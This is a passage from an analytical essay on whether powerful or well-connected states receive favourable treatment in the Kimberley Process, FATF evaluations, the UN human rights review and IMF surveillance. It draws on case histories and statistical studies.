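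Namibia also held the chair that year, through its deputy mines minister, Bernhard Esau. The Insider's *KP chair said Zimbabwe was his primary challenge* reports that when Namibia was elected, the American embassy there warned that Esau might be "boxed in" by government policy, because Namibia's ruling party had long-standing ties with President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. According to Modern Ghana, Esau told the BBC that Zimbabwe had serious problems but needed help to remain "part of the family", and that nobody had shown him evidence of killings at Marange. VOA Zimbabwe's *Kimberly Process Chair Defends Recent Decision Not to Suspend Zimbabwe* reported that Esau later defended the decision not to suspend the country, saying that the diamonds were not funding conflict and that Zimbabwe needed help to comply.

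### From the work plan to the export deal

After November 2009, the consensus rule began to work against Zimbabwe. Its allies had prevented a suspension, but the restrictions on Marange were now in force. Lifting them needed everyone's agreement, so Zimbabwe's critics could block this for the next two years.

In June 2010, Kimberley Process members met in Tel Aviv but failed to agree on Zimbabwe's diamond exports. A month later they approved a limited sale from a stock worth an estimated $1.7 billion, in return for access for the scheme's experts, according to JURIST's *Diamond monitoring body approves limited Zimbabwe trade* (2010). The deal covered two shipments, and Zimbabwe accepted monitoring by a local civil society representative. A second review mission in August found some improvements but concluded that Marange as a whole was still far from compliant, according to *The Kimberley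 Process Derails over Zimbabwe* (2011), an article in Other Facets, the newsletter of the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada.

The annual plenary in Jerusalem that November ended without agreement. The chair, Boaz Hirsch of Israel, said that Zimbabwe should not sell its Marange stones. According to The Insider's *Zimbabwe's diamonds saga*, the African Diamond Producers Association, which had 15 member states, replied that the mines were compliant and threatened unspecified action unless Hirsch withdrew the statement.

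The chair then passed to Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the states that had opposed suspension in 2009. In March 2011 Yamba authorised exports from two Marange operations without the members' approval (Kuriyan, 2011, *Without Members Approval, KP Chair Authorizes Resumption of Zimbabwe Exports*). The United States warned the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and India that it would publish the names of buyers. South Africa's diamond regulator nevertheless told its members in June that they could import Zimbabwean stones like any others, according to Bulawayo24's *South Africa supports Zimbabwe's bid for rough diamonds export* (2011).

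Yamba tried again at a meeting in Kinshasa later that month. Most participants endorsed a text allowing exports, but the United States, Canada and the EU objected, JCK reported. Yamba issued it anyway, as a notice from the chair. Britain's Foreign Office denied that the meeting had reached consensus. Human Rights Watch (2011) criticized the notice for allowing exports without monitoring for abuses, and civil society groups walked out.

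Yamba's notices show that a friendly chair has considerable but limited influence. The chair could announce a decision that the members had not made, and South Africa acted on it. But according to Other Facets, India, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and the United States had declined to accept the June notice by August 2011. These included the main trading and cutting centres, so Zimbabwe still needed the members' actual agreement.

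On 1 November 2011, the Kimberley Process reached an agreement on Zimbabwe's diamond exports. It let two mining companies, Marange Resources and Mbada, export immediately, and let others follow if two monitors found them compliant. *Agreement Reached on Zimbabwe Rough Diamond Exports* (Golan, 2011) reports that the EU brokered the agreement after the United States softened its position. An American official told VOA that the United States could not support the agreement but would not block it, because the scheme had to move past the stalemate (VOA Zimbabwe, *Kimberley Process Clears Zimbabwe Diamonds for Export; US Chairmanship Mooted*).

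The United States' ambition to lead the scheme may also have played a part. In June the selection committee had failed to agree on the United States as vice-chair, and Golan reported that the November deal cleared the way for it to become vice-chair and then chair. China similarly changed its position on Pakistan in the FATF, where it too wanted a senior post. There is no proof of a trade in either case, but when a post is filled by consensus, allies of a state under review can bargain with their support for a candidate.

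The critics had respectable reasons to give way. Bellingham (2011), the British minister responsible, argued that without an agreement, non-compliant mines might export anyway, and that supervised trade would help Zimbabwe's finance ministry collect taxes. The head of the World Diamond Council, the industry body, told JCK that failure to agree might have ended the scheme. Global Witness replied that the deal removed any meaningful link between exports and the 2009 work plan, while the army remained deeply involved in mining.

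Zimbabwe's allies therefore gave it strong but incomplete protection. It avoided suspension, but it spent two years under export restrictions that no other participant had to accept for abuses like those at Marange. The critics lifted the restrictions before Zimbabwe had done what it promised.

### The case for Zimbabwe's defenders

Zimbabwe's defenders relied mainly on the legal argument that its stones could not be conflict diamonds. The Kimberley Process exists to stop rebels from financing wars with diamonds, and Zimbabwe had no rebels or armed conflict. The Zimbabwean government made this argument during the review, and the Russian delegation made it later, in 2009.

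This reading of the definition is correct. Human Rights Watch (2009) called it a "weak excuse" based on a technicality, but it also asked members to interpret the definition broadly enough to include serious human rights abuses, which suggests that the usual interpretation excluded them. A body that punishes states for things its rules do not cover could also be accused of choosing its targets for political reasons.

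But this argument applies only to the killings, which may have fallen outside the scheme. The mission also reported smuggling, which the scheme did cover. More than half of the country's 2008 production was unaccounted for, some shipments had no certificates, and state bodies took part in the illicit trade. The defenders themselves accepted that these were failures of the minimum requirements when they joined the consensus on "significant non-compliance". The definition therefore cannot explain why they refused a suspension for weak controls.

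African governments and parts of the industry also complained that critics were holding Zimbabwe to a "different standard". Other Facets, Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, replied that Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, the Republic of Congo, Ghana, Brazil and Venezuela had all faced corrective measures, in some cases suspension. It argued that the double standard favoured Zimbabwe, because members lowered their demands each time they discussed it. The November 2011 deal fits that description fairly well. However, Partnership Africa Canada was campaigning against Zimbabwe, and the newsletter's own reporting weakens the comparison with Venezuela. In June 2011 the scheme's Participation Committee discussed Venezuela's non-compliance again and passed it back to a working group, so Zimbabwe was not the only weak state to get lenient treatment.

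The best practical defence of assisting Zimbabwe rather than suspending it was that assistance might work better. A suspended country has less reason to let inspectors in, and its diamonds are small enough to smuggle. According to the work plan, Zimbabwe had written to admit its non-compliance and ask for help before the 2009 decision. By June 2011, however, its mines minister was telling members that the country was fully compliant and that they had "abused" it. Members can also assist a country while withholding clearance for its exports until the reforms are complete.

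### Three other cases

The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 after a review mission found that the country was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. No rebels were involved. The government had to rebuild its controls and submit to outside checks before the scheme readmitted it in 2007. No other government is known to have campaigned on Congo's behalf.

Kimberley Process members suspended the Central African Republic on 23 May 2013, after rebels overthrew President François Bozizé earlier that year. Southern Eye (2013), a Zimbabwean newspaper, contrasted this with the scheme's continued certification of the country's diamonds under Bozizé, who had also taken power by force. The newspaper described Bozizé as a friend of South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, and its former president, Thabo Mbeki.

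The suspension did not stop the trade. A year later, the Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014) noted evidence that international shipments still contained Central African stones. Members set terms for resuming some exports in 2015 and fully readmitted the country in November 2024.

Russia's case began in 2022, when Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked Kimberley Process members to discuss whether Russian diamonds were paying for the invasion of Ukraine, and whether to broaden the definition of conflict diamonds. A draft agenda for the June meeting set aside an hour for this, but the item was dropped after Russia, Belarus, the Central African Republic and Kyrgyzstan objected, according to Inquirer's *Top producer Russia thwarts move to redefine 'conflict diamonds'*. The Central African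 Republic could object even though it was still under restrictions itself. BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine 'conflict diamonds' at Botswana meeting* (2022) describes letters showing that Mali also supported Russia.

Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda* (2022) reports that the same thing happened at the plenary that November, when Armenia and Venezuela joined the objectors. They argued that a discussion would "politicize" the scheme, according to JCK. The World Diamond Council's president agreed that a war between two sovereign states fell outside the mandate. Although this is a good reason not to suspend Russia under the current definition, it doesn't justify refusing to debate whether to change that definition.

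| Case | Alleged breach | Allies in the scheme | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 2004 | Exports of unexplained origin | None known to have campaigned for it | Removal until 2007 |
| Zimbabwe, 2009–2011 | Smuggling by state bodies, and killings and forced labour by its forces | Southern African states, the African producers' association and Russia | Work plan and export restrictions, then clearance for two mining companies |
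| Central African Republic, 2013 | Rebels in control of the state and its diamond trade | The overthrown president's friends | Suspension, with full readmission in 2024 |
| Russia, from 2022 | Diamond revenue used to pay for a war against another participant | Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan, Mali, Armenia and Venezuela | No discussion and no penalty |

### Power, friends or the wording of the rules

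The most useful comparison is between Zimbabwe and the Republic of Congo. Both were poor states that had failed to control where their diamond exports came from, and neither case depended on rebel involvement. Yet the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo and kept Zimbabwe. Support from friendly governments easily explains this difference, while general power and the definition of conflict diamonds do not.

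One rival explanation is timing, since the scheme was new in 2004 and removing a member would help establish its reputation. Another is that Zimbabwe was not weak in the diamond trade, whatever its position elsewhere. Marange held a large and valuable stock, and buyers who wanted cheap stones would have preferred to see them exported. But governments' positions don't fit the second explanation well. Israel, a major trading centre, pressed for suspension in 2009, and India and the United Arab Emirates declined to accept the chair's notice in June 2011. The strongest support for Zimbabwe came from neighbours with political ties to its government.

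The Central African case best fits the wording of the rules, because the scheme was set up to deal with rebels who profit from diamonds. It is also consistent with the idea that friendly states protect a country, if that protection is tied to a particular government. South Africa chaired the scheme when it suspended the Central African Republic, but the president it had been friendly with was no longer in power.

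It is unclear from Russia's case which explanation is right, because Russia is powerful, it had allies, and the definition of conflict diamonds does not cover a war waged by a state. Russia also produced about 32 percent of the world's rough diamonds by volume in 2025, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026), so excluding it would disrupt the whole trade. But Russia didn't need any of these advantages to keep itself off the agenda, because its own objection was enough, as a much smaller state's could have been. At the 2023 plenary, which Zimbabwe hosted, Russia rejected any mention of Ukraine's request in the final communiqué, according to the EU's *Kimberley Process*.

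In the FATF, by contrast, large economies such as China and India reportedly defended Russia. After their defeat in both bodies, Western governments acted outside them. The G7 countries have banned non-industrial Russian diamonds above half a carat from their markets, and the EU has put Russia on its own list of high-risk countries.

These four cases probably make friends look more important than they are, because each case attracted attention through a dispute or a penalty. A friendless state that breaks the rules may be removed with little argument, and a state that nobody wants to confront may never face a proposal. Suppose the scheme lets off half of all serious offenders, whether or not they have friends, but newspapers report the decision only when friends and critics clash. Every offender known to have been let off would then have friends, even though friends had made no difference.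 Leniency does sometimes pass without a dispute, as in the Guinean review, which was too cursory to start one. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits each case when there are three explanations and only four cases.

The detailed record on Zimbabwe avoids some of this problem because it shows what the country's allies did at each step. They argued against suspending it, defended it while chairing the scheme, and accepted its exports before the other members had agreed. The record is good evidence that allies can shield a poor state, but not that this happens often in the scheme.

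### Attempts to change the definition

In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed a new definition of conflict diamonds. Kimberley Process members meeting in Dubai that November split over whether the definition should cover state armed forces. Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, Britain and the EU wanted to include them, while many African states did not, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that money from rough diamonds must never fund conflicts of any kind.

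In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, Bin Sulayem (2025) said that 30 participants had supported an updated definition. That is about half the membership, so even a majority vote might not have settled the matter. The Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups in the scheme, said vetoes had come from all sides. Western governments that wanted a broad definition helped block a narrower improvement, and the old wording remained.

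The current definition of conflict diamonds exempts all governments, so on paper it treats them alike. It favours governments over rebels more clearly than it favours strong states over weak ones. In practice, the exemption helps the governments with the most to hide, whether a poor one whose soldiers run a diamond field or a large one fighting a war.

The next plenary, held in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, changed neither the definition nor the consensus rule. Members again blocked Ukraine's attempt to discuss how diamonds finance armed conflict, and failed to agree on a communiqué for the fourth year running. An EU spokesperson called it "untenable" that Russia and its allies had paralysed the scheme. The World Diamond Council will ask Ghana, the incoming chair and a member of the African producers' association, to reopen talks on the definition.

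Members did adopt four decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its 2027 budget, what happens when there is no vice-chair, and who will lead the scheme next. They chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. Armenia was one of the governments that wrote in 2022 to oppose any discussion of Russia.

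## Statistical studies of bias and surveys of participants

Disputes like the one over Zimbabwe are poor evidence of how often reviewers favour a state, because uncontested reviews attract less attention. Statistical studies can include those reviews, but researchers have to reduce each one to a few numbers and have no direct measure of how well a country performed.

### Ranking 106 evaluations

Charles Littrell's *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2021) uses the grades of all 106 countries and territories that had received a fourth-round FATF evaluation by April 2021. Littrell worked at the Central Bank of The Bahamas but presented the paper as personal research. He gave each grade a number from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), squared it, and averaged the squares for each country. He then ranked the countries by their averages, once for technical compliance and once for effectiveness.

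Squaring makes a bad grade very expensive. A low grade counts 16 points and a high one counts 1. The United States, with four high, four substantial, two moderate and one low grade for effectiveness in 2016, scores:

(4 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 16) / 11 ≈ 4.9

On the same scale, Russia's 2019 evaluation scores 5.7 and China's 10.2. A country rated substantial on all 11 outcomes would score 4.0, better than the United States. The United States still ranked fourth in the world because few countries get good grades on most outcomes. The rankings hardly changed when Littrell tried other ways of scoring.

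The two rankings differ enormously for some countries:

| Country | Rank for technical compliance | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Switzerland | 55 | 8 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7 | 74 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |

Technical compliance and effectiveness are only loosely related. Their correlation across all 106 countries is 0.45, so differences in technical compliance account for about a fifth of the differences in effectiveness. A government can copy a model law in a few months, while a competent financial police force takes years to build. Littrell found it difficult to believe that the United States could truly be 77th on one measure and 4th on the other, but the gaps in the table do not prove favouritism, though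 they are a reason to look for it.

Littrell also thought it curious that the FATF had evaluated so many small states before finishing with its own members. Nine of its 37 member countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan, were still awaiting a fourth-round evaluation. But the FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated a larger share of members (28 of 37, or 76 percent) than of other jurisdictions (78 of roughly 153, or 51 percent). The delays matter more for the study itself, because they leave several of the largest economies out of the data.

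### Four regressions on 61 countries

To explain the rankings, Littrell used regression, which estimates how much a country's rank changes with each of its characteristics when the others stay the same. He included only the 38 countries with white majorities and the 23 with black majorities, leaving out the 45 in his Asian, Hispanic and Muslim groups. The regressions therefore exclude China, although the rankings include it.

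Two of the four regressions explain technical compliance and two explain effectiveness. The second regression in each pair adds a marker for a black majority. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative coefficient means a better rank. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance, at the usual 5 percent level.

| Characteristic | Technical compliance | With black-majority marker | Effectiveness | With black-majority marker |
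|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy (log of GDP) | −5.76* | −5.60* | −1.90 | −1.62 |
| Income per head (log) | −8.12* | −6.38 | −11.91* | −7.23* |
| United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand | +58* | +57* | −16 | −18 |
| Small island | −15 | −19 | +33* | +20* |
| Technical compliance rank | not included | not included | +0.30* | +0.27* |
| Black majority | not included | +8 | not included | +22* |
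| Share of variation explained | 44% | 45% | 74% | 78% |

Littrell's regressions don't establish his conclusion that effectiveness grades show a very large bias in favour of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Being one of the four is associated with an effectiveness rank 16 to 18 places better, but neither estimate is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from about 38 places better to 6 places worse, so the data are consistent with substantial favour, no favour or slight harshness. The only significant result for these countries is that they rank 58 places worse on technical compliance than others of their size and income.

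The first effectiveness regression can be written as an equation, with GDP in billions of dollars and income per head in thousands:

effectiveness rank = 66 − 1.90 ln(GDP) − 11.91 ln(income) − 16 (if one of the four) + 33 (if a small island) + 0.30 × (technical compliance rank)

The four countries have a median GDP of $1,745 billion, a median income per head of $50,500 and a median rank of 79th for technical compliance. With those figures, the equation predicts that a country in the group would come 13th for effectiveness and one outside it 29th, a difference of about 16 places. This roughly offsets the effect of the four countries' weak laws. The technical compliance regression predicts that an ordinary country of that size and wealth would rank about 21st for technical compliance. With that rank, it would come 11th or 12th for effectiveness, about 17 places higher than with a rank of 79th.

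So they do about as well on effectiveness as one would expect of large, rich countries, but it is unclear why their weak laws did not lower their ratings. Assessors may have been lenient about the gaps, or the gaps may be in areas, such as duties on lawyers and estate agents, that do little harm to the other outcomes the FATF grades. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What the regressions imply about power

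If power protects a state from bad grades, a larger economy should have its clearest effect on effectiveness, where assessors use the most judgement. Littrell found the reverse. A tenfold larger economy goes with a rank about 13 places better for technical compliance but only four places better for effectiveness, and the second figure is not significant. (His text describes the first as weak too, although his table gives a 2 percent probability of a result that strong by chance.)

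This is weak evidence against favouritism towards large economies. The effectiveness regression holds technical compliance constant, but part of the advantage of size may come through better laws. Including that part raises the advantage from four places to about eight. The small-island marker also absorbs some of the effect of size, since small islands have some of the smallest economies. They rank 20 to 33 places below comparable countries on effectiveness. Small islands are among the weakest states, so if assessors are harsh on weak states, it would show in these rankings. Iceland ranked poorly on effectiveness, at 78th, even though it is a FATF member.

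Doubling income per head is associated with a rank about eight places better for effectiveness. But income per head is a poor measure of power, since small countries can be rich. Higher income pays for trained investigators, who improve real performance, and trained officials, who are better at arguing with assessors. A regression on final grades cannot separate these two effects. This one also omits FATF membership and allies, so it leaves two of the three kinds of power untested.

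In the last of the four regressions, whether a country has a black majority is the most statistically significant predictor. A black majority is associated with a penalty of 22 places for effectiveness (margin of error about 8 to 36). Black-majority small islands lose 42 places in total. Littrell stressed that a racial difference in grades is not the same as racism. Most of the black-majority countries were also very poor, and the 15 poorest had a median income per head of $1,300. Income per head is only a rough measure of the quality of police and courts, so the black-majority penalty may partly reflect weak police and courts as well as any prejudice.

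Littrell admitted that running five- and six-variable regressions on 61 countries could draw an accusation of "data torture". He also tested the patterns for the four countries and the small islands on the same data in which he had noticed them, which is a less obvious problem. A pattern picked out because it is striking tends to look significant even if chance produced it. The Bahamas also belongs to the group with the largest estimated penalty. That is a reason to check the interpretation closely, although it does not make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can repeat the calculations from the published grades.

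### A yardstick outside the FATF

Littrell needed a measure of real performance before he could call the differences bias. The best one he had came from the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, who posed as customers and approached every bank in the world with an address on SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. Some of the approaches carried signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. The researchers recorded whether each bank asked for proper documents, offered an account without them, or did not reply.

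The bank experiment, which gave results for 87 countries, ranked them quite differently from the FATF. The worst quarter of the FATF's effectiveness ranking included 15 of the 23 black-majority countries and only one white-majority country. In the bank experiment, the worst quarter included one of 14 black-majority countries and nine of 43 white-majority ones. The FATF's 15 founding members did only slightly better than chance.

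This is useful evidence that rich countries' banks are less careful than their grades suggest. But it covers only one duty, checking customers, and the FATF grades many other things. Littrell also ranked countries by the share of *all* approaches that led to an improper offer, so a bank that never replied counts as careful. If banks in poor countries reply less often, their countries will look better than they are.

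He added that fines for anti-money-laundering failures fall mostly on banks in rich countries, which he took as a sign that the dirty money is there. The fines could equally be a sign that these countries enforce their rules.

### Friends in the UN's human rights review

The idea that friendly governments protect a state has better statistical support, though the evidence comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, which gives no grades. In the Review, governments comment on one another's human rights records. Each country presents its own record, and other governments then share 140 minutes to make recommendations. The country under review must declare publicly which recommendations it accepts. The organisers draw lots to set the order of reviews, so no state can choose a convenient time.

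Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. Rochelle Terman's theory of criticism among allies predicts that governments will go easier on their partners. She and Erik Voeten tested this by placing each recommendation on a scale of severity:

| Severity | What the reviewer asks for | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing much, or praise | 96% |
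| 2 | General action, such as engaging with a problem | 84% |
| 3 | A specific change in behaviour | 56% |

Governments choose whether to comment on each other, and one commented on the other in only a quarter of the possible pairings. If friendly governments comment mainly to offer praise, an average of the comments would be misleading. Terman and Voeten therefore jointly modelled whether a government commented and how severe its comments were. They also controlled for the difference between the two countries' records on abuses such as torture.

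Governments whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to that of the state under review were 0.13 points less severe, equivalent to 13 in every 100 recommendations moving down one step. A formal military alliance had a smaller effect, of 0.04 points. Countries that bought weapons from the state under review were 0.09 points less severe, but those that sold weapons to it were no less severe.

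Aid donors were milder too. The estimate is 0.64 points, based on the share of a donor's total aid that goes to the country under review. If that share runs from 0 to 1, the full 0.64 applies only to a donor that gives all its aid to that country, and a donor that gives the country a tenth of its aid would be about 0.06 points milder.

Friendly states can be lenient reviewers, even when the government under review represses its critics. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke offered congratulations, and Japan, a donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy. Military allies did sometimes criticise one another harshly, making 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity. States were also more likely to accept criticism from friends. They were six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government one standard deviation closer to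 them in UN voting, and eight points more likely if the recommendation was severe.

These results fit the theory well, but they do not show whether powerful states get softer reviews. The model gives each reviewed country its own baseline and compares how friends and others treat that country, so it measures only favour between particular pairs of states. If every government feared the United States and went easy on it, the whole effect would be included in the American baseline and would not show up as bias.

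A soft recommendation also does not determine an outcome by itself, so the study may understate how much friendly governments can influence FATF listing decisions, which they can block.

### IMF assessments and the bond market

Researchers can use the IMF to study influence over the reviewing body itself. IMF staff regularly review members' economies, but the Executive Board, which represents governments, discusses each review. The published summary gives the Board's view, and directors can change the staff's draft during the meeting, so the summary is partly a judgement by peers.

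Fratzscher and Reynaud (2010), in *IMF Surveillance and Financial Markets*, read 157 of these summaries, covering 36 emerging economies from 2001 to 2007. The sample includes China and Russia but no G7 member. Each author separately scored every summary from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very favourable). They then asked whether influential countries got better scores than their growth, inflation, unemployment, reserves and public finances would justify.

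Assessments were more favourable for countries that had a national on the Executive Board, held a seat on the UN Security Council or had borrowed heavily from the IMF. A similar result for nuclear powers disappeared in other versions of the model.

The authors scored the texts themselves, and the summaries name the country, so their views of a country could have affected its score. They therefore ran a second test that used bond spreads instead of their own reading. A country's *spread* is the extra interest that investors demand for holding its bonds instead of safe ones. If the IMF's assessments are fair, they should be better than investors expect about as often as they are worse, and spreads should not consistently rise or fall when the IMF publishes them. A consistent fall for influential countries would suggest that the IMF flatters them.

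| Characteristic of the country | Fall in spread when the IMF publishes |
|---|---|
| Executive director at the IMF | 12–14 basis points |
| Temporary seat on the UN Security Council | 17–20 basis points |
| UN voting one standard deviation closer to that of the United States | About 10 basis points |
| Larger share of IMF votes | No significant effect |

The spread for a country with an executive director, a Security Council seat and a large IMF loan fell by about 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) in total, roughly a fifteenth of the sample average of 601. If it lasted, a fall of that size would save $40 million a year on $10 billion of new borrowing, but the study measured only the change on the day.

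If influential countries always received favourable assessments, it is odd that investors would keep reacting to them, because the market should have learned to discount them in advance. Fratzscher and Reynaud replied that publication can still remove the remaining uncertainty. They also accepted that, for heavy borrowers, investors may have seen a favourable text as a sign that the IMF would keep supporting the country, which is a kind of insurance and not necessarily bias.

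They thought this explanation less convincing for countries with a Security Council seat. But earlier studies they cite found that such countries receive larger IMF loans, and investors who knew this could have reacted to the prospect of a rescue there too. In that case, powerful connections would still have helped these countries, but through lending rather than a softer review.

The finding that voting shares had no effect fits Randall Stone's distinction between formal and informal power. Votes hardly matter if the Board rarely divides, but a director who sits on it can still ask for softer wording. None of the G7 countries was in the sample, however, so the test cannot show how the IMF treats its largest shareholders.

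### Who gets suspended

Political scientists have compared suspensions, a harsher consequence than a bad assessment, across many organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014), in *The Punishment Phase*, counted 95 suspensions since the Second World War, 53 of them after coups, rigged elections, repression and similar political failings. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* gives a later count of 101 suspensions from 1939 to 2022, almost 70 percent of them for such reasons.

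The study avoids the main problem with the Kimberley cases by including failings that never led to a dispute. It starts from a global list of political failings between 1980 and 2007, punished or not, and compares those that led to suspension with those that did not. Organisations rarely suspended states. They were more likely to suspend a state that was weak, had been suspended before, or had committed a severe offence. Allies of the United States seemed somewhat less likely to be suspended, but the effect was not statistically significant.

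In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas extended the data to 2010 and looked more closely at what makes a state important to others. Members shielded states with large oil reserves in particular. Organisations with more members, or with voting rules that let more members block a decision, also suspended fewer states. This is consistent with the effect of consensus rules in the FATF and the Kimberley Process.

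Oil is a more specific measure than GDP because it captures what other governments would lose in a quarrel. Members may also spare oil-rich states for a reason other than bias, since governments with oil money can ignore outside pressure and members may decide that suspending them would achieve nothing. Oil does not always protect a state from suspension, as the FATF suspended Russia.

Strictness may not rise or fall steadily with a state's power. A researcher writing for The Monkey Cage (2014), a political science blog, reported that organisations suspended middle powers most often. The suggested reason was that organisations depend on strong states for money, while the weakest states have little ability to change after a penalty. If so, a study that looks only for a steady trend could underestimate how well the strongest states are protected.

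Newer work studies states that leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book covers 534 organisations and 198 states over a century. UNU-CPR's *Exit from International Organizations*, a podcast about the book, describes how powerful states may use the threat of leaving to bargain for changes in an organisation. A brief on current departures by United Nations University (2026) cites both the book and President Trump's January 2026 order to withdraw the United States from a number of international bodies.

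Threats like these are difficult to capture in data on penalties, because when reviewers soften a report for fear that a state will walk out, there is no suspension or departure to count. *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, by Burmester and von Borzyskowski, makes an easier comparison, between many organisations that responded differently to the same invasion by one powerful state. Because the offender and the offence are the same, such a comparison can isolate the effect of an organisation's rules and membership, but it cannot show whether a weaker invader would have fared worse.

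### What participants report

People who take part in reviews see things that no dataset contains, but only from their own side. In 2014, the IMF found that around a fifth of country authorities felt they were treated less evenhandedly than advanced economies. An official knows every argument over the report on their own country but has only the published text for the others. Officials whose countries get bad reports also have a motive to blame the reviewer. Because some officials would complain about a fair system and others would fail to notice an unfair one, the share who complain is not an estimate of how much bias there is.

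Reviewers' statements about their own conduct are more valuable, particularly when they are unflattering. Terman and Voeten cite an African diplomat who would "think twice" about criticising Western donors such as the United States and Britain in the human rights review. Another diplomat told the same researcher that many states use the review to protect and support one another, especially against criticism from Western Europe. These accounts describe how reviewers soften comments to favour rich donors or fellow members of blocs of poorer states, but two interviews are not enough to establish how often this happens.

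Testimony about procedure is also useful because others can check it. Littrell, an official in a country outside the FATF, wrote that the FATF's secretariat and Plenary can adjust the assessors' grades, and that non-members typically do not learn of the changes until the decision is made. If so, members can argue their case at a stage when non-members cannot, which would make the procedure unequal even if nobody intended to favour anyone.

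Maslen (2023), in *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force*, a briefing for an anti-corruption research service, found little literature on how poorer countries view the FATF, and noted that many of their officials' opinions have probably never become public. The complaints that did appear were mostly about who writes the standards, not about individual grades. During Mexico's presidency in 2010–11, the FATF's own leadership pointed out that regional bodies did not participate on equal terms and pressed for them to have a greater role. Like the unnamed participants' account of the blocked reforms, this supports the view that powerful states exert influence through the rules.

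Reviews inside and outside the IMF concluded that it paid too little attention to weaknesses in advanced economies before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The IMF's 'Surveillance'* (2015). The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office judged that the IMF had been optimistic about financial innovation in the United States and slow to see the risks. The office listed political constraints among the causes, along with organisational problems and poor internal governance.

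Either reluctance to criticise a major shareholder or an honest mistake would explain that failure. According to the Australian central bank's account, there was a strong belief at the time that banks in advanced economies were sound. An economist who believed this would have written much the same report as one who was afraid to criticise. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need drafts or emails in which staff raised a concern and then dropped it.

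The IMF's scrutiny of large members remained incomplete after the crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis* found that a five-year gap between in-depth reviews was too long for the largest financial centres. Lombardi and Woods's *The Politics of Influence* (2016) found that evidence from aid-dependent countries supports the view that IMF surveillance works where the IMF has bargaining power. A country that needs money could therefore have to act on criticism that other countries could ignore.

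### Testing for grades just short of referral

The FATF's thresholds for referral allow a sharper test. An accountant who suspects that staff are splitting invoices to avoid a $10,000 approval limit can look for a cluster of invoices at $9,900 and a gap just above $10,000, without knowing what each purchase was worth. Researchers have applied the same logic to money laundering. In work that Littrell summarises, Nershi (2020) found suspicious trades on many cryptocurrency exchanges grouped just below a required trading volume.

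In the fourth round, 20 failing grades on the 40 Recommendations led to referral. True performance should not change abruptly at that number, so if governments did not bargain over their grades, about as many countries should have 18 or 19 failing grades as 20 or 21. An excess just below 20 would suggest that some governments had argued for better grades to avoid referral. The ratings from 2014 to 2026 are in a public table, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF updated consolidated assessment ratings*.

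Since there are four tests for referral, a better measure is how many single-grade changes would reverse a country's result. The United States in 2016 and China in 2019 were each one grade away from referral, and Malta was one grade away from avoiding it. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the same calculation for every evaluation would show whether large states tend to avoid referral in close cases.

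Favour is hard to detect because so few countries fall close to the limit. Suppose that 24 do, and that 12 of them belong on each side. If three of those that should be referred get a better grade, the split becomes 15 to 9. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about 15 percent of the time, which is too often for the split to be good evidence of favour. The probability falls to about 3 percent only if five countries get a better grade, making the split 17 to 7. Powerful states near the limit are too few to test alone unless favour is very common.

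Clustering can also have an innocent cause. A government that expects 21 failing grades may rush two laws through parliament before the assessors arrive. Its 19 failing grades would then be accurate, and the threshold would have prompted reform, as the FATF wanted.

The cut in the limit from 20 failing grades to 15 helps with this. If states bargain to stay under the limit, the cluster of countries just below it should move from 18 and 19 failing grades to 13 and 14. General improvement in countries' laws would lower every country's number of failing grades but would not create a new gap at exactly 15. That improvement has been large. Across 113 jurisdictions with follow-up reports, technical compliance has risen by an average of 12 percentage points since the fourth round began, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index*. The comparison will need most of the fifth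 round's results. Even then, last-minute laws could explain a shift in the cluster as well as lenient assessors could.

To separate favour from merit, researchers would need the confidential draft grades, so that they could see which ones rose before adoption. Call a grade *pivotal* if raising it would keep the country out of referral. The model would be:

chance of an upgrade = a + b × pivotal + c × powerful + d × (pivotal and powerful)

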